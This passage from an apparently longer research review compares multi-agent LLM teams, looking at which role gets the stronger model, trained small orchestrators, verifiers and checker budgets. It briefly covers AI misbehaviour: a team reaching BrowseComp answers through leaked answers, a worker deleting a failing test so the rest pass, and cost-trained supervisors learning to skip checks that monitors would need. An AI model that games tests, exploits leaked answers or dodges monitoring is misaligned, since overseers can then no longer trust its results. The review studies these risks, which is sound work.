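If a question needs two facts, s is 0.6 and r is 0.95, the team is right 54% of the time. Raising s to 0.8 would lift this to 72%, while raising r to 0.99 would lift it only to 59%. For a question about one long record that needs no dividing, s and k are both 1. If r is 0.6, a better reader could raise the team's accuracy from 60% to, say, 90%, while a better supervisor would not help. These numbers are invented, but they show why the stronger model should go to whichever role fails more often, which varies with the kind of work.

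Cai and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On PopQA, where most questions ask for a single fact, the AI judge scored teams with a 32B supervisor slightly lower than teams with a 1.7B one. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the answer depends on several linked facts, the larger supervisor raised the judge's score from 56 to 70.

### Time to think

A supervisor can also do better with the same model if it reasons for longer before acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web searches, calculations and reading files. In the paper's system, a supervisor directs three workers, one for each of these jobs, and each role can run with or without written reasoning.

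With reasoning off, an 8B supervisor scored 7.9% with 1.7B workers, 12.7% with 8B workers and 13.3% with 32B workers. With the supervisor's reasoning on, the scores were 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%, a difference of one question between the smallest and largest workers. The 8B team matched a 32B model that reasoned and used the tools by itself.

In one case, the supervisor without reasoning tried to use a video analysis tool that didn't exist, and repeated the call 15 times until it ran out of turns. With reasoning on, it recognised that it had no such tool and used one web search to find the line of dialogue it needed.

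Worker size may also have mattered less because the supervisor used its workers less often. Across all the study's benchmarks, reasoning cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the supervisor stopped using its workers.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's capacity drives the results, but their numbers are better evidence that reasoning helps than that size does. With reasoning on for every model and 8B workers, an 8B supervisor scored 24.8% and a 32B supervisor scored 21.2%. These scores are low and the models are small, so the pattern might not hold for the strongest models.

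Reasoning by the supervisor added only 0.6 seconds per question, because the team then needed fewer steps, whereas reasoning by the workers added 6.1 seconds. The supervisor's reasoning also helps oversight by giving a monitor a written account of why it divided the task as it did. But reasoning sometimes made things worse. The supervisor might treat a source as inaccessible without trying to open it, or word a search to favor the conclusion it had already reached. In that case, even an honest worker could return misleading evidence.

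### Stronger models in the same roles

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on much more capable models and published it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report released with the model. The questions came from an internal test of difficult searches. In the teams, only the workers could search, not the supervisor.

| Supervisor | Workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 4.5 alone) | None | 74.8% |
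| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |

Replacing the supervisor in an all-Sonnet team with Opus added 18.9 points, and replacing the workers with Opus as well added another 6.9. This supports Cai and colleagues' finding, and the comparison is fairer because both roles get the same upgrade. The cheaper Haiku workers did slightly better than the Sonnet workers, but this may be chance.

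The worker upgrade looks more valuable if the builder counts failures. Under an Opus supervisor, replacing Haiku workers with Opus ones cut the failure rate by about two-fifths, from 13.0% to 7.7%. That could justify the price for a task where a wrong answer has very serious consequences.

The advantage of a team over a single agent can also be small. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.73% on BrowseComp for the best single-agent arrangement and 86.57% for a team. Anthropic had corrected both scores after an improved check found more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. The team's run had 11 such cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, the team still got 8 right. A supervisor that received only the correct answer and a few lines of evidence might not have noticed the leak.

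## Small trained supervisors directing stronger models

A builder can also make the weakest model the supervisor. In 2025 and 2026, several developers trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to direct some of the strongest models then available commercially. The small supervisors and their stronger workers often did better together than the strong models did alone. This seems to contradict the evidence from search teams, where a more capable supervisor usually produced better questions.

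### How ToolOrchestra works

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B supervisor called Orchestrator, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. It receives the user's task, any preferences the user has stated (such as searching only local files, for privacy), and a list of tools. Some are ordinary tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The others are language models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and several models that specialise in coding or mathematics. Each listed model has a short description, which another model wrote after reading how the listed model handled ten sample tasks.

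At each turn, Orchestrator generates reasoning about what to do next, calls a tool or model, and receives the result. It can take up to 50 turns.

Su and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, scoring several attempts at each task. The score combines correctness, cost in dollars, time taken and the number of calls to each tool. The training software rescales each of these to run from 0 to 1 across the batch of attempts, with 1 for the cheapest and fastest. It then multiplies each by a weight that reflects the user's preferences:

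R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong

Suppose one attempt is correct and costs $0.10, another is correct and costs $0.30, and a third is wrong and costs $0.20. With a weight of 1 on correctness, 0.5 on cost and 0 on everything else, they score 1.5, 1 and 0. Orchestrator therefore learns to save money, but gets no reward for a cheap wrong answer.

The available tools and their prices change from one training task to the next, so Orchestrator can't rely on always choosing the same tool. NVIDIA, where most of the team worked, reports using only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts for the training.

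### Scores and costs

Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields; FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests whether agents call software functions correctly. In the table, "alone" means the model had search and code tools but no other models to call. Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| Arrangement | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
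|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | $0.302 |
| GPT-5 supervises | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | $0.178 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 supervises | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | $0.525 |
| Qwen3-8B supervises, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | $0.276 |
| Orchestrator supervises | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | $0.092 |

Orchestrator scores highest and costs less than a third as much as GPT-5 alone. The saving is clearer than the accuracy gain, which is only 2 to 2.5 points. OpenAI had also reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a result Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

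The comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B isolates the effect of training, since the two supervisors are the same size and have the same tools. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Before training, the model sent far too much work to GPT-5.

GPT-5 was a worse supervisor than even the untrained 8B model because it mostly delegated to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A model can evidently know a great deal and still choose workers badly. But this doesn't show that small models make better supervisors, because Su and colleagues didn't give GPT-5 the training they gave the 8B model. NVIDIA suggests that small models benefit from being "unburdened by excessive knowledge", but this experiment didn't test that.

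Orchestrator also did better than the other supervisors when Su and colleagues gave it workers it hadn't seen in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1. But its scores fell from 37.1 to 22.0 on HLE and from 80.2 to 48.8 on τ²-Bench. GPT-5 was no longer among the workers, and good delegation apparently couldn't make up for its absence.

### Choosing workers and writing instructions

Choosing a worker, often called routing, is a fairly narrow skill. The supervisor has to learn which models tend to succeed at which kinds of task, and what they cost. It gets plenty of feedback because every training attempt ends with a right or wrong answer. Dividing a task is harder because the supervisor has to understand the problem well enough to identify what would solve it, and new problems have to be divided in new ways.

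The best evidence for this distinction comes from Sakana AI. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B supervisor to write plans of up to five steps. For each step, the supervisor selects a worker, writes an instruction, and specifies which earlier results the worker may read. For a programming problem, it might assign the algorithm to one model and the code to another.

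The Conductor was trained on 960 problems. A plan scored 1 if it led to the right answer, 0.5 if it led to a wrong one, and 0 if the software couldn't read it. Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best worker. Without being told to, it learned to add planning and checking steps for hard programming problems and to use shorter plans for factual questions.

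When Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3B version in the same way, it learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions. The 7B version still scored higher on programming problems, which they attribute to its better instructions. It therefore seems that choosing workers needs very little capability, while larger models keep writing better instructions. The comparison covers only two small models, so it can't show how much a far larger supervisor would add.

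Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught both skills to another 7B supervisor, Uno-Orchestra, partly by imitation. They first trained it on 61,201 successful examples from a stronger supervisor, then used reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions. At each turn, it can answer directly or divide the task, choosing a worker and a type of action (such as running code) for each part. During reinforcement learning, the workers had only anonymous labels that changed with each task, so the supervisor couldn't rely on a model's reputation.

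Its nine workers ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing workflow system, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. It beat 22 systems, including ToolOrchestra. These results show that a small model can learn to divide tasks usefully, though some of its skill came from a larger model through the 61,201 examples.

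Sakana AI has since turned its research into a commercial product, *Sakana Fugu*, which looks to the customer like a single model but can assemble a team of other companies' models. In Sakana AI's early test results, the larger version, Fugu Ultra, beat the best single model by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and the smaller version scored below the best single model on all three. Fugu Ultra's margin may be small because the workers already scored above 90% on two of the benchmarks.

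### A comparison of 260 arrangements

These systems came from developers trying to make a team work. Kim, Gu and colleagues instead asked when teams help at all, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: workers who never communicate, workers who debate with each other, workers under a supervisor, and a mixture of supervision and debate. One Anthropic model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, setup and benchmark. The tools, task prompts and token budgets were the same for all of them, so a team couldn't do better just by using more tokens, as Anthropic's team of research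 agents may have done.

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a supervised team scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. Its workers could read company filings, news and operating data separately, and the supervisor then combined what they found. On a Minecraft planning test, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to checking the inventory and a third to crafting, and used much of its budget on messages between them.

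Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a team is unlikely to help if one agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on two tests of software and command-line work. But supervised teams did 19% worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, even though single agents averaged 34% there. Debating teams also gained slightly on office tasks where single agents averaged 63%.

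The statistical evidence for the rule is also weak, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks and aren't independent. The key term in the analysis measures whether adding agents helps less when the single agent is already good. Correcting for the grouping by benchmark raises its p-value, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance, from 0.004 to 0.105. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) raises the same problem. The result that holds after the correction is that models that do well alone also do well in teams. The published version of the study fairly calls the threshold a practical selection rule.

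### Weak supervisors over strong workers

In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. These are the scores for supervised teams:

| Company (strong and weak model) | Strong supervisor, weak workers | Weak supervisor, strong workers | Strong model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano) | 19% | 21% | 34% |
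| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7) | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash) | 18% | 23% | 37% |

With all three companies' models, the team did better with the strong model as worker than as supervisor. But the differences were only two to five questions on a 100-question benchmark and could easily be chance.

Kim and colleagues also report, in a figure caption, that a team of strong Anthropic workers with a weak Anthropic supervisor beat the all-strong team by 31%. The caption gives the all-strong team a score of 32%, but the study's results table implies 43%. The table is probably more reliable, because the study's discussion of limitations also describes the mixed supervised teams as worse than the all-strong ones. The claim that a weaker supervisor improves a team therefore depends on one company's models and a number that the study reports inconsistently. With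 OpenAI's and Google's models, replacing only the supervisor with a weak one lowered the score by 13 or 14 points.

In this experiment, a weak model in either role usually made results much worse, whereas in Cai and colleagues' search experiment and Anthropic's own tests, the supervisor mattered more than the workers. None of the weak supervisors in this experiment were specially trained for the job, so it is a poor guide to how Orchestrator or the Conductor would perform.

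### Can the supervisor judge the answer?

A supervisor can raise a team's score without being able to recognise a wrong answer. Suppose one worker gets 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of coding questions right, while another does the reverse. If half the questions are of each kind, choosing workers at random gives 70% correct answers. A supervisor that always matches the question to the right worker gets 90% without reading any answers, but the 10% that are wrong go to the user uncorrected.

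The main results of these studies are final scores, costs and which workers the supervisor chose. They don't measure how well the supervisor judges its workers' output. To measure judgement separately from routing, a researcher would have to show the supervisor a mixture of correct and incorrect answers from stronger models, and record its true positive and false positive rates. Running the same test before and after training would show whether learning to route also improves judgement.

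The basic Conductor can't evaluate the workers' output, because it writes the whole plan before any worker starts and the last worker's output becomes the answer. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can read the result and write a second plan. On one programming benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, this version moved work to Claude and Gemini, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain may have come from recognising poor answers or from the extra calls it made to workers, and the final score doesn't show how many wrong answers it accepted.

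Sakana AI's other research system, *TRINITY* (2025), leaves the judging to a stronger model. A small coordinator repeatedly chooses a model and assigns it to think, work or verify, and the run ends when the verifier accepts the solution. This is a sensible way to work around the coordinator's limits if the only concern is mistakes. But if the strong models might misbehave, the coordinator is relying on one of them to report on another, and may be unable to tell whether the report is honest.

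Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how well supervisors catch errors, but they compare kinds of team instead of supervisors of different ability. Supervised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves less often. The study is widely cited for finding that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams of isolated workers and only 4.4-fold under a supervisor. Those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures and don't count the wrong answers that got past the supervisor, so they are less relevant here than they sound. Across all six benchmarks, supervised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%.

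Training on outcomes and cost could also discourage checking. In Uno-Orchestra's reward, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and a wrong one at most 0.1. Suppose a team is right 80% of the time, and an extra check raises its cost from 0.2 to 0.5 on the reward's scale of 0 to 1. The check reduces the reward for each correct answer by 0.03, so it raises the average reward only if it corrects about 3 in every 100 answers. A check that finds a serious problem once in a thousand runs would lower the average reward, and training would tend to remove it.

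Misconduct that produces a correct-looking result is a bigger problem. If a worker deletes a failing test and the remaining tests decide the reward, the supervisor learns to send that worker more bugs. A small supervisor might be easier to trust than its workers, but this training doesn't reward it for looking for cheating that the final check misses. Developers would still need a separate monitor.

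## One benchmark, five kinds of work: measuring which role needs the better model

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one kind of work, and they used different models and software, so it is hard to tell why they disagree about roles. Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, built AgentCARD, which runs the same models through the same software on five kinds of work and moves them between roles.

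### Sixteen teams and five benchmarks

In each team, the supervisor writes a numbered plan before the worker starts. Every step must name the exact tool, its inputs and what to do if the tool fails, so that the worker has no decisions left to make. The worker then follows the plan, though it may try another tool if one fails.

The supervisor never sees the results, so unlike the supervisors in Liu's bug-repair team and Cai and colleagues' search team, it can't ask a follow-up question or reject bad work. This probably limits how much a better supervisor can add.

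Four models that developers rent by the token (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1) fill the two roles in all 16 combinations. Jiang and colleagues also tested open models that a builder can run on rented chips, namely Qwen3.5 with 4 or 27 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 or 120 billion. The tasks come from existing benchmarks:

- Medical records: *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 tasks, written by clinicians, on a simulated hospital record system with 100 patients. According to *Medmarks* (2026), an agent has to finish within eight rounds of requests.
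- Finance: FinanceBench asks 150 questions about company filings. An example in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) is how much customers owed the packaging company Amcor at the end of its 2020 financial year.
- Mathematics: IMO-AnswerBench sets competition problems, and the worker can run Python code.
- Open tool use: Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, connect agents to real services such as search engines, databases and messaging apps. An agent sees between 6 and 37 tools for each task and needs only 2 to 8 of them.
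- Coding: SWE-bench Lite supplies the same kind of bug reports that Liu used.

### What each role costs

The sixfold gap between the worker's cost and the supervisor's is a median across different kinds of work. The ratio was 2.1 on medical records, 4.3 on coding, 6.2 on finance, 10.2 on open tool use and 13.8 on mathematics.

Most of the difference comes from the worker rereading the record of its own work at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, the worker rereads 225,000 tokens over 10 steps and 950,000 over 20. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, while the plan stays short. Medical tasks need only a few requests, so the record never gets very long.

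In one set of finance runs, the supervisor wrote an average of 634 tokens per question and the worker read 239,071. The average FinanceBench filing has 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so the worker read the equivalent of about two filings per question.

For the open models, Jiang and colleagues calculate the cost per task by dividing the cost of renting the chips by the number of tasks completed. They assume the builder runs a thousand tasks at once. Running one at a time would nearly double the cost per task.

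### Dividing the gain between two upgrades

Suppose a builder upgrades both roles and the team's score rises. The builder could test each upgrade separately to see how much it contributed, but the result may depend on which model fills the other role. Jiang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here it averages what an upgrade adds to the score when made first and when made second.

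Let a(p, q) be the team's score, where p is 0 for a weak supervisor and 1 for a strong one, and q does the same for the worker. The shares are

supervisor = ½[a(1,0) − a(0,0)] + ½[a(1,1) − a(0,1)]

worker = ½[a(0,1) − a(0,0)] + ½[a(1,1) − a(1,0)]

and they always add up to the full gain, a(1,1) − a(0,0). These are the finance scores for the two sizes of Qwen3.5:

| | 4B worker | 27B worker |
|---|---|---|
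| 4B supervisor | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| 27B supervisor | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The larger supervisor lowers the score by 8.7 points with the small worker and by 2.7 with the large one, so its share is the average, −5.7. The larger worker adds 31.3 points under the small supervisor and 37.3 under the large one, so its share is +34.3. The loss from the larger supervisor is 13 questions in one case and 4 in the other, and some of that could be chance. The gain from the larger worker is at least 47 questions, which is much too large to be chance.

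In *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues argue for this kind of averaging because the result of testing one upgrade at a time depends on the starting team. But the average can hide how much the value of one upgrade depends on another. On coding, the 27B Qwen worker lowered the score by 8.4 points under the 4B supervisor and raised it by 7.3 under the 27B one. A builder with these models should therefore upgrade the supervisor first and then the worker, but the worker's share of about −0.5 makes its upgrade look unimportant.

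### Which role gained more

The table lists the supervisor's share and then the worker's, in percentage points. In the mixed teams, the builder pays per token for the supervisor and runs an open model as the worker.

| Kind of work | Open models | Rented models | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | +29.0, +3.0 | +11.7, +5.0 | +5.0, +5.0 |
| Finance | −5.7, +34.3 | 0.0, +6.0 | +6.7, +9.4 |
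| Mathematics | −3.1, +28.1 | 0.0, +3.1 | +5.6, +8.1 |
| Open tool use | −1.5, +12.6 | +1.4, +2.5 | +2.0, +5.9 |
| Coding | +20.0, −0.5 | +25.3, +22.6 | +8.9, +0.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that work on medical records needs the better model as supervisor, while finance, mathematics and open tool use need it as worker. In coding, the answer depends on scale. Only the supervisor upgrade helped the Qwen teams, but replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with GLM-5.1 helped a great deal in either role.

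These results make sense given the tasks. Much of a medical task is choosing the right request to the record system, and the plan already specifies that request. With a 27B supervisor, even the 4B worker scored 88%, compared with 92% for the 27B worker. On finance, the supervisor can tell the worker to open the balance sheet, but the worker still has to find the right figure in a very long document.

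In one of Bandi and colleagues' tool-use tasks, the user wants the abstract of a paper and the start date of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate, which a supervisor could not know when writing the plan. When Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models working alone, 63% of the failures they diagnosed came from errors such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or misreading results, and 37% came from using the tools badly. In AgentCARD, stopping too early and misreading results would mostly be worker failures.

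The mathematics result also has some support from older models. Yang and colleagues divided an agent into four parts, which plan once at the start, reason about the next step, act, and reflect on failures. When they replaced Llama 3 8B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the acting part had a Shapley share of 44 points in mathematics and 66 in theorem proving, compared with 4 and 1 for the planning part. On operating-system tasks the reasoning part had the largest share, at 46 points, but in AgentCARD the worker both reasons about the next step and acts.

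Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested newer models on coding. Their agents had to rebuild 200 programs by running them and reading their documentation, without seeing the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol supervised, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did the delegated work. When Luna only explored the program and planned, the team got 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. This suggests that coding needs a strong model to write the code as well as to direct it, although here the strong supervisor did both. On a second benchmark that supplied an outline of the code, help with writing code was worth more than help with planning.

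### How firm the verdicts are

The evidence for giving the worker the better model is strong with the open models, but the differences elsewhere are small. Among rented models and mixed teams, those with the better worker score 1 to 6 points higher than those with the better supervisor in finance, mathematics and tool use. Jiang and colleagues give margins of error of about 2 to 3 points for each score, which look too narrow. With 150 finance questions and scores near 50%, the usual margin is about 8 points either way. Bandi and colleagues needed a thousand tasks to reduce their margin to 2.5 points. The rented models' medical scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests a sample of only 60 tasks. Comparing teams question by question would narrow these margins, but probably not enough to settle differences this small.

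The verdicts for rented models also depend on a single upgrade, from MiniMax to GLM. Averaging each model's score over its four partners gives a rougher check that uses all 16 teams. On medical records, the gap between the best and worst models is 21 points for workers and 16 for supervisors. This reverses the original medical verdict, so a builder using other models shouldn't rely on that verdict. In coding, the gap is 23 points for supervisors and 14 for workers. In the other three kinds of work, it is about 3 points larger for workers than for supervisors.

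How well two models work together can matter more than either of these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.4% on open tool use when it followed GPT-5.4's plans and 79.1% when it followed GLM-5.1's. On coding, GPT-5.4 supervising MiniMax scored 76.2%, but the pair scored 48.1% with the roles swapped.

Jiang and colleagues report that mixing models gains up to 44 points. That figure comes from the first of these coding teams, compared with a same-cost blend of the two single-model teams. One of those two, MiniMax in both roles, scored only 20.2%. The gain is 8 points over the best single-model team available at that cost.

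A builder can deal with much of this uncertainty by testing a few teams on a sample of the real work. Jiang and colleagues picked the team that did best on a random half of each benchmark's tasks. On four of the five benchmarks, this was usually the best team overall, and on finance it was usually the second-best.

### Gain for the money

The role that gains most from a better model may not be the best place to spend money. Suppose the better model costs twice as much per token in either role and uses the same number of tokens. On open tool use, upgrading the worker then adds about ten times as much to the bill as upgrading the supervisor. In the mixed teams, upgrading the worker added 5.9 points and upgrading the supervisor added 2.0, so each extra dollar would buy about three and a half times as many points if spent on the supervisor.

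On mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 supervising the 27B Qwen model solved 80.6% of the problems at $0.108 each, while Opus in both roles solved 80.2% at $1.283 each. The worker has to be good enough, but beyond that point a more expensive one may add nothing. On finance, the 4B Qwen model supervising the 27B one scored 60.0% for less than a cent per question. No team of rented models scored as high, so a strong supervisor would have been a waste of money there.

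### Adding a verifier

Jiang and colleagues then added a verifier that reads the plan before the worker starts. It checks whether the plan covers the whole request, whether each step names a real tool and usable inputs, and whether later steps use results that earlier ones produce. They instructed it to approve the plan unless it finds a specific defect, because models asked to find errors tend to report too many. If it finds a defect, the supervisor revises the plan, up to two times.

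MiniMax was the worker in each of these teams, and the work was open tool use:

| Supervisor | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5%, $0.043 | 83.8%, $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4%, $0.042 | 75.3%, $0.050 | 80.4%, $0.070 |

The team scored 83.8% when GLM planned and GPT-5.4 verified. Swapping the two models lowered the score to 75.3%. It also cost more, partly because GPT-5.4 uses fewer tokens to check a short plan than to write one.

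Jiang and colleagues infer that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the supervisor. Without a verifier, GPT-5.4's plans succeeded 80.4% of the time and GLM's plans succeeded 69.9% of the time. So GPT-5.4 could improve GLM's plans as the verifier, but GLM made GPT-5.4's plans worse.

A simple model helps explain the rule. Suppose the supervisor's plan is sound with probability s, the verifier flags a share d of the bad plans and f of the sound ones, and a revised plan is sound with probability r. One round of checking changes the share of sound plans by

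(1 − s) × d × r − s × f × (1 − r)

The first part is the bad plans repaired, and the second is the good plans spoiled. If the verifier can't tell good plans from bad, d and f are equal and the expression reduces to d × (r − s). Checking then helps only if revised plans are better than the originals. This is close to the rule if the revision mostly follows the verifier's advice.

But a verifier that can tell sound plans from unsound ones may help even if it plans less well. With s at 0.8, r at 0.7 and d at 0.5, a verifier that flags one sound plan in ten raises the share of sound plans by about 5 points, while one that flags half of them lowers it by 5. The rule is therefore too strict in general. GLM's result is also some evidence against it, because checking its own plans raised GLM's score by 4.6 points.

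We can use the same four teams to calculate a Shapley split between supervisor and verifier, which Jiang and colleagues don't do. By this split, replacing GLM with GPT-5.4 adds 7.2 points in the verifier's role and subtracts 1.3 in the supervisor's. GPT-5.4 is the better planner, but with this worker and on this kind of task, it was more useful as the verifier.

That would be an important result for oversight if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Even if Jiang and colleagues used all 500 tasks that Bandi and colleagues have made public, the margin of error on a difference between two teams would be about 5 points. The 8.5-point gap between the swapped teams exceeds that margin, but the 3.4-point gain over the best team without a verifier does not, and GLM's effects as a verifier are borderline.

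The only other test was on finance, where adding the 27B Qwen model as a verifier raised the score of a team of MiniMax and GLM from 53.3% to 62.7%. The two Qwen models by themselves answered only four fewer questions correctly, at a small fraction of the cost.

A wider test provides some evidence that verifiers help. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses TeamBench, in which six models worked on 28 tasks with separate permissions for the planner, executor and verifier. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points, about as much as removing the planner. However, removing a role also reduces the team's total computation, which may explain part of the drop.

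AgentCARD also doesn't test a model working alone, so it leaves open whether these tasks need a team. Bandi and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 alone passed 75.6% of the tool-use tasks, compared with 72.4% when it filled both roles in AgentCARD, but this comparison is rough because the software differed. In TeamBench, the full team passed 36.0% of tasks and a single agent with the same information passed 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) likewise found a gap of only 1.5 points between a team and a single agent after tuning the instructions for both.

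AgentCARD's verifier is also not a monitor, because it checks the plan before the worker acts and doesn't check what the worker then does. A plan to make the tests pass by deleting the failing one could still meet the criteria of covering the request, naming real tools and ordering the steps correctly. The instruction to approve by default is sensible for ordinary mistakes, where false alarms spoil good plans, but a monitor looking for rare and serious misconduct might need to approve less readily.

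The models and prices date from spring 2026, and Jiang and colleagues expect newer models to change which teams are best. They think their conclusions about roles may last longer. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because most of the gaps between the two roles were much smaller among the rented models than among the weaker open ones.

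## Splitting a budget between producing answers and checking them

Adding a verifier helped some of Jiang and colleagues' teams and hurt others. It also uses money that could have paid for a better worker or more attempts. A short formula makes these three options comparable.

### What a checker is worth

Let p be the share of a worker's answers that are right. The checker passes right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, so t is 1 minus its false positive rate and f is 1 minus its true positive rate. Of all the answers, pt are right and pass, while (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

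pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after checking = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds that the worker's answer is right, multiplied by the ratio of the checker's pass rate for right answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. If 70% of the worker's answers are right, the odds before checking are 7 to 3. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds to 7 to 1, so 87.5% of accepted answers are right. A checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve the odds, however much of the budget it uses.

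Suppose the builder can afford one upgrade, and both options cost the same per attempt. A better worker would be right 80% of the time. A better checker would pass only 10% of wrong answers. For 1,000 tasks, the results are:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 630 | 90 | 280 | 87.5% |
| Better worker | 720 | 60 | 220 | 92.3% |
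| Better checker | 630 | 30 | 340 | 95.5% |

Buying the better worker yields 90 more right answers than buying the better checker, but also 30 more wrong ones. If a rejected task is worth nothing, the checker is the better purchase only when the harm from a wrong answer is more than three times the benefit of a right one.

If the team retries each rejected task until an answer passes, the last column becomes the success rate. The better checker then gives the higher rate, although it needs about 1.5 attempts per task instead of 1.3.

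This assumes that all tasks are equally hard. On a task that the worker can't do at all, every answer that passes is wrong. A checker that passes 30% of wrong answers has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten wrong attempts. Retrying until something passes can therefore turn a visible failure into an error that nobody notices.

### Buying more attempts

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the formula to a team that makes N attempts at a task and submits one at random from those that pass. Let s be the chance that a single attempt passes, which is pt + (1 − p)f. The team succeeds with probability

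(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the checker formula, which caps the success rate. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts increases. With the original worker and checker in the example, the success rate is 63% with one attempt, 81% with two and 86% with three, but more attempts cannot raise it above 87.5%.

Extra attempts help less than a model's average success rate suggests, because real tasks vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. They actually did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With far more tries, the model found a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer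 was right for only about 43% of them.

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses a pilot to decide how to use a budget. The builder runs the available models several times on tasks with known answers, and records which answers were right and which ones the checker passed. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how much difficulty varies, how often the models fail on the same tasks, and how often the checker is wrong. It then calculates the expected success of each arrangement the budget allows and picks the best. The options include one model or a mixture of two, between one and nine checks per answer, and stricter or more lenient pass marks.

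Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points the planner fell short of the best arrangement in hindsight. The checker was a simulation for MATH, the public test cases for CodeContests, and a pool of eight language models for the other two benchmarks.

| Rule | MATH | CodeContests (programming) | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
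|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.4 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.8 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Mix all the models equally | 16.7 | 2.3 | – | – |
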